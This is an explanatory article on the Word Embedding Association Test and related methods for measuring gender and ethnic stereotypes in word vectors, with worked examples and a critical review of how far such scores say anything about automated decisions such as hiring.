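# Measuring group stereotypes in text and using them to judge automated decisions: word-embedding association tests and their limits

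## What does it mean to learn a stereotype from text?

Language software usually learns from a very large collection of text which words tend to go together. Some of these pairings involve groups of people: women and nursing, men and engineering, the first names common in one ethnic group and words for unpleasant things. Since 2016 researchers have built tests that measure the strength of such pairings, and the best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). These tests measure text, so claims about automated decisions need separate evidence. Many people nevertheless take a high score as a warning that a system that screens job applications or ranks search results will treat some groups worse than others.

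### Stereotypes

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a category of people that someone applies to any member of the group before knowing much else about them. (Some economists define it more narrowly, by how far the belief exaggerates a real difference between groups.) Text can carry several things that a reader might loosely call a stereotype. If nine nurses in ten are women, text that mentions women nurses nine times as often as men nurses carries a true statistic. Text in which every man on a hospital ward is a doctor carries an exaggerated belief. Text can also carry liking or disliking without any claim about what members of a group do, as when the names of one ethnic group often appear near unpleasant words.

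Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) drew a similar distinction among their results in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the *Science* paper that made WEAT known. Some of the associations they found were morally neutral, such as the preference for flowers over insects. Others, about race and gender, were problematic. A third kind were "simply veridical" and matched the actual distribution of men and women across careers and first names. The same arithmetic produced all three kinds, so telling them apart requires information beyond the score, such as employment statistics.

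A stereotype can be accurate or inaccurate. The review *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* argues that stereotype accuracy is one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology, though studies of beliefs about nationalities have found them inaccurate. Even an accurate belief about a group can lead to a wrong judgment about an individual. In the example above, someone who assumes from the job title alone that a nurse is a woman will be right nine times in ten but wrong about every male nurse.

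### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that appear nearby, without being given a definition. The two classic methods are word2vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe (Stanford, 2014). In outline, word2vec moves through the text a few words at a time and adjusts the vectors to better predict each word's neighbours. GloVe first counts how often every pair of words occurs close together in the whole collection, then searches for vectors whose products reproduce the logarithms of those counts. Both methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Today's large language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, but they too learn from which words occur together.

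Counting how often a group word and a job word appear side by side can mislead, because writers tend to leave the expected thing unsaid. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) notes that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is far more frequent than "male quarterback". A program that only counted pairs would therefore rate "nurse" as a more male word than "quarterback". In the embedding, however, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". The vectors reflect the whole range of a word's neighbours, so two words can end up close because they share contexts, even if they seldom appear next to each other.

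"Close" here usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those in opposite directions score −1. For example, a two-dimensional toy embedding might have woman = (1, 3), man = (3, 1) and nurse = (1, 2). For nurse and woman, the numerator is 1×1 + 2×3 = 7 and the denominator is √5 × √10 ≈ 7.07, which gives 0.99. For nurse and man, the numerator is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 and the denominator is the same, which gives 0.71. Doubling the nurse vector to (2, 4) changes neither score, because only the vectors' directions matter.

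Both of those similarities are high, which is unsurprising because, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, nurses, women and men are all human. Their evidence of bias is the inequality between the similarities, here a difference of 0.28. The size of that difference is hard to interpret. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) acknowledged in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the later *Science* paper, that distances between embeddings "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". They compared sets of words for this reason, and also because most words have several meanings and any single pair gives a noisy measurement.

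### The analogies that made the issue known

What caught people's attention in 2016 was a piece of vector arithmetic. Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a direction, and in a good embedding the direction from "woman" to "man" is roughly the direction from "queen" to "king". A program can use this to solve puzzles of the form "man is to king as woman is to what?". Bolukbasi and colleagues tried it on a popular set of word2vec vectors that covered 3 million words and phrases from Google News in 300 dimensions. They found

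$$\overrightarrow{\text{man}}-\overrightarrow{\text{woman}}\approx\overrightarrow{\text{computer programmer}}-\overrightarrow{\text{homemaker}}$$

and also that father is to doctor as mother is to nurse. Professional journalists had written much of the underlying text, so careless writing on the open web could not be the whole explanation.

The team then used a program to generate word pairs that differ the way "she" differs from "he", and paid ten crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half the judges saw a gender stereotype in pairs such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. The same procedure also produced queen–king and ovarian cancer–prostate cancer, where gender is part of the words' meaning. When the team ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end.

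They used a thought experiment to argue that this does harm. Carnegie Mellon University's directory had 127 nearly identical web pages for its computer science graduate students, which differed only in the students' names. They said that a search engine that used the embedding to find related terms would rank John's page above Mary's, because male names lie closer to computing words. This is plausible, and researchers were already trying word vectors in web search, but nobody had built this search engine and checked its rankings.

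### The Implicit Association Test

The tests that followed borrowed their design from a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. A participant sorts words or pictures on a screen as fast as she can by pressing one of two keys. In practice rounds she sorts names as Black or White, and then other words as pleasant or unpleasant. Then she does both tasks together, pressing one key for Black names and pleasant words and the other for White names and unpleasant words. In later rounds the pairing is switched, so that White names share a key with pleasant words. If she is faster after the switch, psychologists infer that she associates White people with pleasantness more strongly than she does Black people. The score is relative, so it cannot distinguish warmth towards one group from coldness towards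 the other.

The effects in the original experiments were large. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report that 32 participants sorted faster when flowers, rather than insects, were paired with pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.35. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. With 26 participants and names typical of White and Black Americans, the effect size was 1.17. Stored associations are the usual explanation for the difference in speed, but the mental effort of switching between sorting rules may also contribute, and so may one category standing out more than the other.

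The text version replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. This assumes that a quick response and a small angle both reflect closeness in meaning. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues caution that effect sizes from text and from people are not on the same scale, because an IAT measures one person at a time, while an embedding pools the writing of a very large, unrepresentative group of people and doesn't show how they differ from one another.

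### Do IAT scores predict what people do?

Psychologists have argued since at least 2009 about how well scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predict behaviour. They mostly use the correlation *r* between a person's score and some measure of behaviour, such as how far she sits from a Black stranger. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in behaviour that the score accounts for. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, pooled 122 research reports on topics from race to consumer choice and found an average *r* of .274 for the IAT, against .361 for asking people about their attitudes. For behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT did better than self-report, at .236 against .117. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and four fellow sceptics put the figure for race IATs at only .148, which lowers the estimated share of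 variation from about 5.6% to about 2.2%.

Much of the gap came from differences in which correlations were counted. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, re-examined both data sets and found that the sceptics had counted any correlation with something arguably discriminatory, whether or not there was reason to expect one. These included 33 correlations with how people treated or judged White people, which averaged −.02. Under the 2009 rules, the sceptics' data gave an average correlation of .204. The three also argued that even correlations this small can matter to a society if they affect many people, or the same person repeatedly. The sceptics replied, in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, that IAT scores "are not good predictors" of discrimination by any method of counting, and that the claim about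 society rested on untested assumptions.

These positions are partly compatible, because a score can be nearly useless for predicting who will discriminate and still reflect something that adds up over a million encounters. But that cumulative effect was calculated, and nobody in that exchange had observed it.

A larger meta-analysis suggested that no single average describes how well implicit measures predict behaviour. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 reports with 36,071 participants. Standard IATs correlated with behaviour at about .10. Across all the implicit measures, they expected 90% of true effects to fall between −.14 and .32. The average correlation was .37 in thirteen studies with a favourable design, including a close match between the test and the behaviour, and .02 in six studies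 with an unfavourable design. The median study had 40 participants, far too few to detect correlations as small as .10.

The most recent exchange concerns *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in 2025), which reports a single large experiment. It was an "adversarial collaboration", a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute design together. The team included Eric Uhlmann from the 2009 meta-analysis and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock from the sceptical one. They gave 2,114 White Americans several indirect measures, several questionnaires and laboratory tasks in which participants could discriminate. The questionnaires explained about 45% of the variance in behaviour, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5% more.

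Critics objected even to the 2.5%. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, a blog post of December 2025, noted that two of the four indirect measures were near-identical versions of the IAT, and that the other two contributed little to the combined score. The two versions may agree only because they are the same sort of task. A follow-up post, *Willful Incompetence* (2025), granted that IAT scores pick up reliable differences between people but questioned what those differences mean. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, reanalysed the data using a model in which one general racial attitude underlies both kinds of measure, and the separate contribution of the indirect measures was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .23). This result is less secure than it looks, because the printed model has eight unknowns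 in the links between its factors and only six variances and covariances to estimate them from, which makes the split between "general" and "implicit" partly arbitrary.

On average, then, the IAT's link with behaviour is small, and it depends heavily on how well the test matches the behaviour. These correlations can't be assumed to hold for machines. The link might be much stronger in a program, because its vectors can feed directly into its output, as a person's reaction times never do. It might also be absent, so it has to be measured.

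### Decisions and harms

An automated decision here means a choice between a limited number of actions, such as inviting or rejecting an applicant, that software makes or informs and that affects someone's livelihood or well-being. The thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) examines such decisions and notes that in practice the software more often advises a human than acts alone.

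Two terms keep the measurements apart. An association score is any measure of a link between a group and an attribute inside a text model (the literature calls it "intrinsic"). A decision gap is a measured difference between groups in what a system decides or gets wrong ("extrinsic"). One common decision gap is the true positive rate gap, the difference between groups in the share of people with a given true label whom a classifier labels correctly. For a label *y* and groups *a* and *b*, with Ŷ for the classifier's answer, Y for the truth and G for the group, it is

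$$P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\,G=a)-P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\,G=b)$$

If software that assigns occupations from short biographies recognises 300 of 400 male surgeons and 120 of 200 female surgeons, its rates are 75% and 60%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap compares rates, so the unequal numbers of men and women do not affect it. It also does not count people wrongly labelled as surgeons, so software with no gap can still make that mistake more often for one gender than the other.

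In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) use a distinction between allocational harm, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly between groups, and representational harm, where it portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A search engine that completes a query about women with an insult causes representational harm even if nobody loses a job because of it. Blodgett and colleagues insist that representational harm counts as harm in its own right.

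They also found that researchers had been conflating the two. Of 146 papers on bias in language software up to May 2020, 30 gave unfair allocation as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite later effects they had not measured, typically on résumé filtering, as a reason for the work. One example they give is a sentence from Bolukbasi and colleagues about the risk of bringing bias into real-world systems.

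Before word vectors lead to a rejection letter, developers choose a model, train it on past cases and set a cut-off, and a person often makes the final decision. An association in the text can weaken at any of these steps. A gap in decisions between groups can also arise without any influence from the text, for instance because the past cases already favoured one group. So when is an association found in text evidence about a decision?

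## How does the Word Embedding Association Test work?

WEAT needs only a set of word vectors and four lists of words. Two lists, X and Y, hold the target words, usually names or terms for two groups. The other two, A and B, hold the attribute words. In the test on gender and careers, X contains eight men's first names (John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill) and Y contains eight women's (Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna). A contains eight career words, including executive, salary and office, and B contains eight family words, including home, parents and wedding. A high score means that the men's names are more strongly associated with the career words, relative to the family words, than the women's names are.

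### From four lists to one number

The calculation takes one target word at a time. For a word *w*, it averages the cosine similarities with all the A words and subtracts the average for all the B words:

$$s(w,A,B)=c(w,A)-c(w,B)$$

Here *c*(*w*,A) is the average cosine similarity between *w* and the A words, and *c*(*w*,B) is the same for the B words. A positive value means that *w* is closer on average to the A words than to the B words, and a negative value means the reverse. In the earlier toy embedding, with "woman" as the only A word and "man" as the only B word, "nurse" has an *s* of 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28.

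A and B stay the same throughout a test, so *s*(*w*) is enough as a short form. The test statistic adds up these values over X and subtracts the total for Y:

$$S(X,Y)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

X and Y must be equally long, or the longer list would weigh more. Dividing S by the number of words in each set gives the difference between the two sets' means. If *c*(X,A) stands for the average similarity between an X word and an A word, that difference is

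$$\big[c(X,A)+c(Y,B)\big]-\big[c(X,B)+c(Y,A)\big]$$

which has the same structure as the Implicit Association Test. The first bracket corresponds to the rounds in which flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and the second bracket to the rounds with the pairing switched.

A difference between cosines has no natural unit, so WEAT's effect size *d* borrows one from the words themselves. It divides the difference of means by the standard deviation of *s* over all the target words, X and Y together:

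$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the mean values of *s* in the two target sets, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

### A worked example

Suppose X contains rose and tulip, Y contains wasp and beetle, A is a list of pleasant words and B is a list of unpleasant ones. In this example with invented numbers, rose has an average similarity of 0.28 to the pleasant words and 0.18 to the unpleasant ones, so its *s* is 0.10. The *s* values for the other words are 0.06 for tulip, −0.04 for wasp and −0.08 for beetle.

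The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The average of all four words is 0.01, and the words lie 0.09, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.09 away from it. The squares of those distances add up to 0.0212. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0728, so

$$d=\frac{0.14}{0.0728}\approx 1.92$$

This is close to 2, the maximum for *d*. The standard deviation in the denominator includes the gap between the two sets, so a wider gap raises both the numerator and the denominator. The maximum occurs when both flowers have one value and both insects another, which makes the standard deviation exactly half the gap.

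That ceiling matters for anyone who interprets the score by the conventions of psychology. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, describe *d* as analogous to Cohen's *d*, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But Cohen's *d* for two groups divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit. A WEAT score of 1.5 would be about 2.3 on Cohen's scale.

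*d* is easier to interpret when squared and divided by four, which gives the share of the variance in *s* that lies between the two target sets. In the example, this is 1.92² ÷ 4 ≈ 0.92. Whether a word is a flower or an insect therefore accounts for 92% of the variation in *s* among the four words, and differences within the two sets account for the rest.

*d* can stay the same even when the *s* values change a lot. Adding 0.20 to every *s* would make all four words, including the insects, lean towards pleasantness, and dividing every *s* by 100 would shrink the gap to 0.0014, but in both cases *d* would still be 1.92. A high score therefore means that the two target sets separate cleanly, but it doesn't show how far apart they are in cosine terms or whether the Y words are closer to B than to A.

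A score calculated by hand may differ from the software's. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original code calculates the standard deviation by dividing by the number of words minus one, rather than by the number of words. This changes the 1.92 above to 1.67 and lowers the maximum from 2 to 1.73. The choice makes little difference to the standard tests, because the maximum is 1.94 with 16 target words and 1.98 with 50.

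### Where the p-value comes from

A gap between two short lists of words might be a fluke of how the words happen to fall. WEAT checks this with a permutation test, which pools the target words, divides them into two equal halves in every possible way and computes the test statistic for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions that score at least as high as the real one:

$$p=\Pr_i\big[S(X_i,Y_i)\ge S(X,Y)\big]$$

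(The preprint of the *Science* paper by Caliskan and colleagues describes this in words as shuffling the attribute words, but its formula splits the target words, and May and colleagues do the same.) Four words allow only six equal splits:

| First half | Second half | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| rose, tulip | wasp, beetle | 0.28 |
| rose, wasp | tulip, beetle | 0.08 |
| rose, beetle | tulip, wasp | 0.00 |
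| tulip, wasp | rose, beetle | 0.00 |
| tulip, beetle | rose, wasp | −0.08 |
| wasp, beetle | rose, tulip | −0.28 |

Only the real split reaches 0.28, so *p* is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest *p* possible with six splits, because the real split always counts as one of them. Even though the flowers and insects separate perfectly, the result is well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test is also one-sided, so listing the insects first would change *d* to −1.92 and *p* to 1.

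The preprint's formula has > where the one above has ≥, so it leaves out the real split, and *p* in this example would be zero. May and colleagues chose ≥ as the more conservative version. They also explain that the original code, instead of counting splits directly, drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to their test statistics and took the p-value from the curve's upper tail. Applied to the four words, this method gives about 0.048, which would count as significant, even though a direct count over six splits can only give multiples of 1/6.

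Longer lists make the problem much smaller, since 16 target words allow 12,870 equal splits and 50 allow about 126 trillion. But May and colleagues found that their own data did not always follow a normal curve, so they tested every split when there were 100,000 or fewer. When there were more, they sampled 99,999 splits and counted one extra as a success, which made their smallest possible p-value 0.00001.

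With the normal curve, the p-value adds nothing to *d* except the number of target words. If there are *N* of them, the real split lies

$$z=\frac{d\sqrt{N}}{2}$$

standard deviations above the average random split (with the *N* − 1 version of *d*). Take two results from the preprint. The career test has 16 names and a *d* of 1.81, which puts it 3.6 standard deviations out, with a p-value of about 0.00015. A test with 64 European American and African American names has a lower *d*, 1.41, but is 5.6 standard deviations out, with a p-value of about one in 100 million. The weaker effect has a far smaller p-value because its lists are four times as long. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) includes a warning on this point: a large effect size doesn't guarantee greater statistical significance.

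A small p-value means that dividing the listed names by group produces a bigger gap than nearly any other way of dividing them. Because the names are not a random sample of all names, a new list might give a different result. May and colleagues argue that WEAT can detect bias but not its absence, so a high p-value does not show that a model is unbiased.

### The ten standard tests

Caliskan and colleagues took most of their word lists from psychologists' experiments, and the ten resulting tests became the standard set. The table below combines list sizes from Ono and colleagues with the preprint's scores for text and the human scores it compares them with. The preprint has no figures for the last two tests.

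| Test | Targets (X / Y) | Attributes (A / B) | Words per target set | Words per attribute set | *d*, text | *d*, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 2 | Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| 3 | European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
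| 4 | The same groups, names from a résumé experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 25 | 1.50 | no IAT |
| 5 | As in test 4 | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | 16 | 8 | 1.28 | no IAT |
| 6 | Men's / women's names | Career / family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| 7 | Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 8 | Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| 9 | Mental / physical diseases | Temporary / permanent | 6 | 7 | – | – |
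| 10 | Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 8 | – | – |

The first two tests reuse the words from the original IAT experiment. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, listed flowers such as rose, tulip and marigold, insects such as bee, wasp and horsefly, instruments such as violin and flute, and weapons such as gun and hatchet. The pleasant words include family, happy and peace, and the unpleasant words include crash, rotten and ugly. The psychologists wanted words that their students would know and could sort without hesitation. This standard suits a timed task, but it has little to do with whether a word is common in text or has only one meaning.

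Test 3 has names such as Adam, Harry, Nancy and Katie in one set and Jamel, Lavar, Tia and Latisha in the other. Tests 7 and 8 reverse the arrangement of test 6, with school subjects as the targets and gender words (he, brother, son; she, sister, daughter) as the attributes. Most of the subject words are predictable, such as algebra, calculus and equations for mathematics and poetry, dance and sculpture for the arts. However, the science list includes NASA and Einstein, and the arts list for that test includes Shakespeare. Text about either man presumably uses "he" and "his" often, for reasons unrelated to science or art. The two names at least shift the test's result in opposite directions, since one is in the science list and the other is in the arts list.

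Caliskan and colleagues ask whether the association found by the mental illness test is a prejudice, and who should decide if it needs correcting. They cite an IAT study in which people stigmatised mental illness more than physical illness, and they report finding the same in word embeddings.

Researchers have kept using the test's word lists. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) counts 34 papers since January 2020, from language-technology and fairness conferences alone, that used WEAT or its sentence version. By then, other researchers had translated the tests into six more languages. In August 2026, Ono and colleagues used all ten tests on seven models and listed adaptations for images, speech and video.

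### Text scores beside human scores

For the main results, Caliskan and colleagues used word vectors that GloVe's inventors had trained on 840 billion words of web text. The collection covers 2.2 million word forms, each represented by 300 numbers. Using ready-made vectors left the team with fewer choices to make. They picked the largest collection because they needed vectors for uncommon names. A pilot study with raw counts of neighbouring words had given much weaker results.

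All eight scores match the human results in direction. *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a blog post about the draft from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the team replicated every result they tested. They repeated the tests with word2vec vectors from Google News and again found large, statistically significant effects in all of them. May and colleagues later reran tests 1, 3 and 6 on the same GloVe vectors and got the same values, 1.50, 1.41 and 1.81.

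The career result is particularly strong. Its *d* of 1.81 is close to 1.94, the maximum possible with 16 names, and gender accounts for about 87% of the variation in how far the names lean towards career or family words. For the 64 names in test 3, the group accounts for about half of the variation. For the mathematics and arts words, it accounts for about 30%, although a *d* of 1.06 still counts as large by the usual convention.

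The same test can give quite different values of *d* with different vectors. Ono and colleagues used a smaller set of GloVe vectors, trained on 6 billion words and with 100 numbers each. The career test scored 1.72, close to the original, but the names in test 3 scored only 0.95. They also found that many scores change once the vectors' uneven geometry is corrected.

The effect sizes in the last two columns of the table are on different scales, so they don't show that text is slightly more biased than people about flowers and much more biased about careers. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against comparing the p-values, because the subjects in their experiments are words rather than people.

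Greenwald and colleagues measured how much each of 32 students slowed down when insects, rather than flowers, shared a key with pleasant words. They divided the average slowdown, 0.234 on a logarithmic scale, by the standard deviation between students, 0.173, to get an effect size, *d*, of 1.35. The human *d* is therefore large when students slow down by similar amounts. WEAT's *d* doesn't include variation between people, and is large when the words within each set resemble one another. A small p-value in the human test is evidence that the effect is more than chance variation between students, while in WEAT it means that few random divisions of the same words would produce a difference as large.

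The human figures also vary more than the table suggests. The same flower and insect data give 1.19 instead of 1.35 when response times are analyzed in plain milliseconds. The order of the rounds matters even more. Greenwald and colleagues combined the flower and weapon tests, using a slightly different formula, and found an effect of 2.30 among students who started with the easy pairing and 0.78 among those who started with the hard one.

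The sizes also don't match across tests. The test of careers and family has the largest score in text and the smallest in people. Across the six tests with scores for both, the rank correlation between text and people is −0.03, which is effectively zero. Six tests are far too few to draw a firm conclusion, especially when some of the human data come from 32 students in a laboratory and some from 28,108 visitors to a website. Still, the evidence supports a match in direction but not in strength.

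### The résumé names

Tests 4 and 5 come closest to a real decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned very White-sounding names to half of the résumés and very African American-sounding names to the other half. They had picked the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, checked them with people in public places around Chicago, and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many people did not recognise as African American.

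Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés for each call from an employer, and applicants with African American names about 15. Since the names were assigned at random, the applicants' qualifications could not explain the gap. A White name increased the rate of calls as much as eight extra years of experience would.

Caliskan and colleagues took 16 names for each group from this experiment and compared them with pleasant and unpleasant words. The score was 1.50 with the 25-word attribute lists and 1.28 with the eight-word lists. They connected this with hiring by assuming that closeness to pleasant words could stand for an invitation to interview. Later in the preprint, they write that a known case of prejudicial decision making "can be replicated by biases latent in language".

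This claim goes too far, because they did not measure any decisions. They reproduced only the direction of a difference between two lists of names. A *d* of 1.50 does not measure the gap between 10 résumés and 15, and the score would have been the same if employers had called both groups equally often. It is also very close to the 1.41 for the names in test 3, which psychologists had chosen for a key-pressing task unrelated to jobs. Almost any lists of distinctively White and African American names would probably score about as high on these vectors, so the result for the résumé names is little evidence about hiring in particular.

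Bertrand and Mullainathan deliberately varied the quality of the résumés in their experiment, although the preprint describes them as identical. A better résumé brought 30% more calls to applicants with White names and a much smaller increase to those with African American names. The effect of the name therefore depended on the rest of the application. A WEAT score for names can't represent this because the test includes no information about the application.

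There could still be a link, because the same social attitudes could shape both employers' hiring and what people write on the web. The names' positions in the embedding would then correlate with employers' choices without having caused them.

Caliskan and colleagues give a better-founded example elsewhere in the preprint, though they call it a straw man. In it, a program rates the mood of a film review by adding up how strongly each word is associated with positive words. Replacing an actor's European American name with an African American one will typically lower the rating. The association changes the output because the program only adds up associations. It would not necessarily do so in software that learns from past decisions which words to weigh and how heavily.

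Researchers could have tested the assumption more directly with data from the résumé experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan had callback rates for individual names, which they used to test whether employers were reacting to social class. Each name's *s* could have been compared with its callback rate, separately for the White and the African American names so that the overall gap between the groups would not by itself create a correlation. If the assumption were right, the names closer to pleasant words should have received more callbacks within each group. The preprint only compares one whole list of names with the other.

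## What do associations in text correspond to in the world?

Researchers have compared the association scores of some words with other data, but nobody has compared each résumé name's score with its callback rate. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the scores of jobs and first names with official statistics. Others have since compared association scores with census records, attitude tests, readers' impressions of news text, judges' votes and pay.

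### Jobs and first names

The single-word version of WEAT, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), gives each word *w* its own score:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{c(w,A)-c(w,B)}{\sigma_w}$$

The numerator is the same difference as in WEAT, the word's average similarity to the A words minus its average similarity to the B words. The denominator, $\sigma_w$, is the standard deviation of this one word's similarities to all the A and B words, whereas WEAT's *d* divides by the standard deviation across the target words. In the occupation test, A and B are the female and male terms from the mathematics test.

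Suppose, with shorter lists and invented numbers, that "nurse" has a similarity of 0.40 to "she", 0.36 to "woman", 0.22 to "he" and 0.18 to "man". The two averages differ by 0.18 and the standard deviation of the four similarities is 0.092, so the score is 1.95. The maximum is again 2 if the lists are equally long. As with *d*, a small gap between the averages can produce a high score.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues calculated this score for 50 occupations and compared it with the percentage of women in each, using 2015 data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90, so the scores account for 81% of the variation in women's share. The vectors covered only single words, so the team shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped the ones they could not shorten.

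They also tested 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly, Jesse and Jordan, against the 1990 census. This is a harder test than using names like John and Mary, but the correlation was still 0.84. Some names, such as Will, are also ordinary words, so the team had first removed the 20% of names whose vectors were least similar to those of other names.

The occupation scores did not depend much on the choice of vectors, since scores from GloVe and word2vec correlated at 0.88. Even a correlation of 0.90 between the scores and the share of women in each job leaves a good deal of error for any single job. The typical error in predicting a job's share of women is √(1 − 0.81), or about 44%, of the standard deviation of the shares. If that standard deviation were 30 percentage points, predictions would typically be off by about 13 points.

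Aylin Caliskan told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the models capture "the human biases and also statistical facts". The occupation result is evidence that they capture statistical facts, but the same scores could also reflect bias, because people's beliefs about who does a job usually resemble the statistics.

### A century of American text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison back to 1910. They averaged the vectors of words for women into one vector, $v_f$, and those of words for men into another, $v_m$. An occupation's score is then the difference between its distances from the two:

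$$\|w-v_m\|-\|w-v_f\|$$

A positive score means the occupation is closer to the words for women. With modern Google News vectors, the scores and the 2015 employment figures shared about 50% of their variation, well below the 81% for WEFAT. The two results come from different vectors, occupations and formulas, so it is hard to tell why the 50% figure is lower.

For their historical analysis, Garg and colleagues used nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, that other researchers had trained on American books and other texts. Scores and census figures were related in every decade, but the shared variation was as low as 12%. A single line fitted to all the decades explained 24% of the variation, and allowing for differences between decades raised this only to 30%. They concluded that a given score corresponds to roughly the same percentage of women in any decade. That may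 be true on average, but with three quarters of the variation unexplained, the score is a poor guide to the share of women in a particular job in a particular decade.

The average score over all the occupations moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, while women's share of those jobs rose. Any two series that rise over the same decades will appear to match, so the relation within each decade is better evidence than this shared trend. Even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were consistently closer to the words for men, perhaps because writers of the period used "he" for any worker.

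The results for ethnic groups were weaker. Garg and colleagues represented each group by its common surnames and compared the scores with the 2010 census. The scores and census figures shared 28% of their variation for Hispanic workers and only 6.5% for Asian workers. The occupations closest to Asian surnames included professor, scientist and physicist, which fits the "model minority" stereotype. They had to exclude "smith" because it is both a job and a common White surname. They could not measure associations with Black Americans because Black and White Americans share too many surnames.

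Garg and colleagues also tested whether the vectors capture beliefs about character, which employment statistics can't show. They used surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated how strongly they associated adjectives, such as headstrong, quarrelsome and fickle, with men or women. For the 230 adjectives common enough to test, the ratings were clearly related to the embedding scores from the same period, but the two shared as little as 9.5% of their variation.

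Comparisons across time also assume that a score means the same thing in each set of vectors. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, tested this assumption for a different measure, the one Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. The average score fell towards zero as they increased the number of dimensions, and the number of dimensions could affect the score more than the choice of text did. In some cases, changing it reversed whether Twitter or Wikipedia appeared more biased. Historical scores are therefore comparable only if researchers train every decade's vectors in the same way. Garg and colleagues repeated their analysis with vectors from a second training method.

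Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) went back further in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings from Google Books*, following 14 groups, including Irish, old and poor people, from 1800 to 1999. At least half of the traits most closely associated with the groups changed from one decade to the next, while the traits' average pleasantness stayed about the same. A test with a fixed list of attribute words could miss this turnover. Most of the period has no surveys to compare the scores with, so the case for trusting the oldest scores depends largely on how well the method works for recent decades.

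Charlesworth later worked on a study of 115 years of text that added newspaper and web sources to the books. She told Kellogg Insight, in *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?*, that "hidden messages that continue to persist" lie beneath the visible progress.

Most of this work treats each group separately, so it can't show whether text portrays Black women differently from Black men or White women. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024) introduced a procedure for extracting stereotypes about combinations of race, gender and class. The occupation stereotypes it extracted, covering 143 jobs, broadly agreed with labour statistics.

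### Fact, belief or habit of writing

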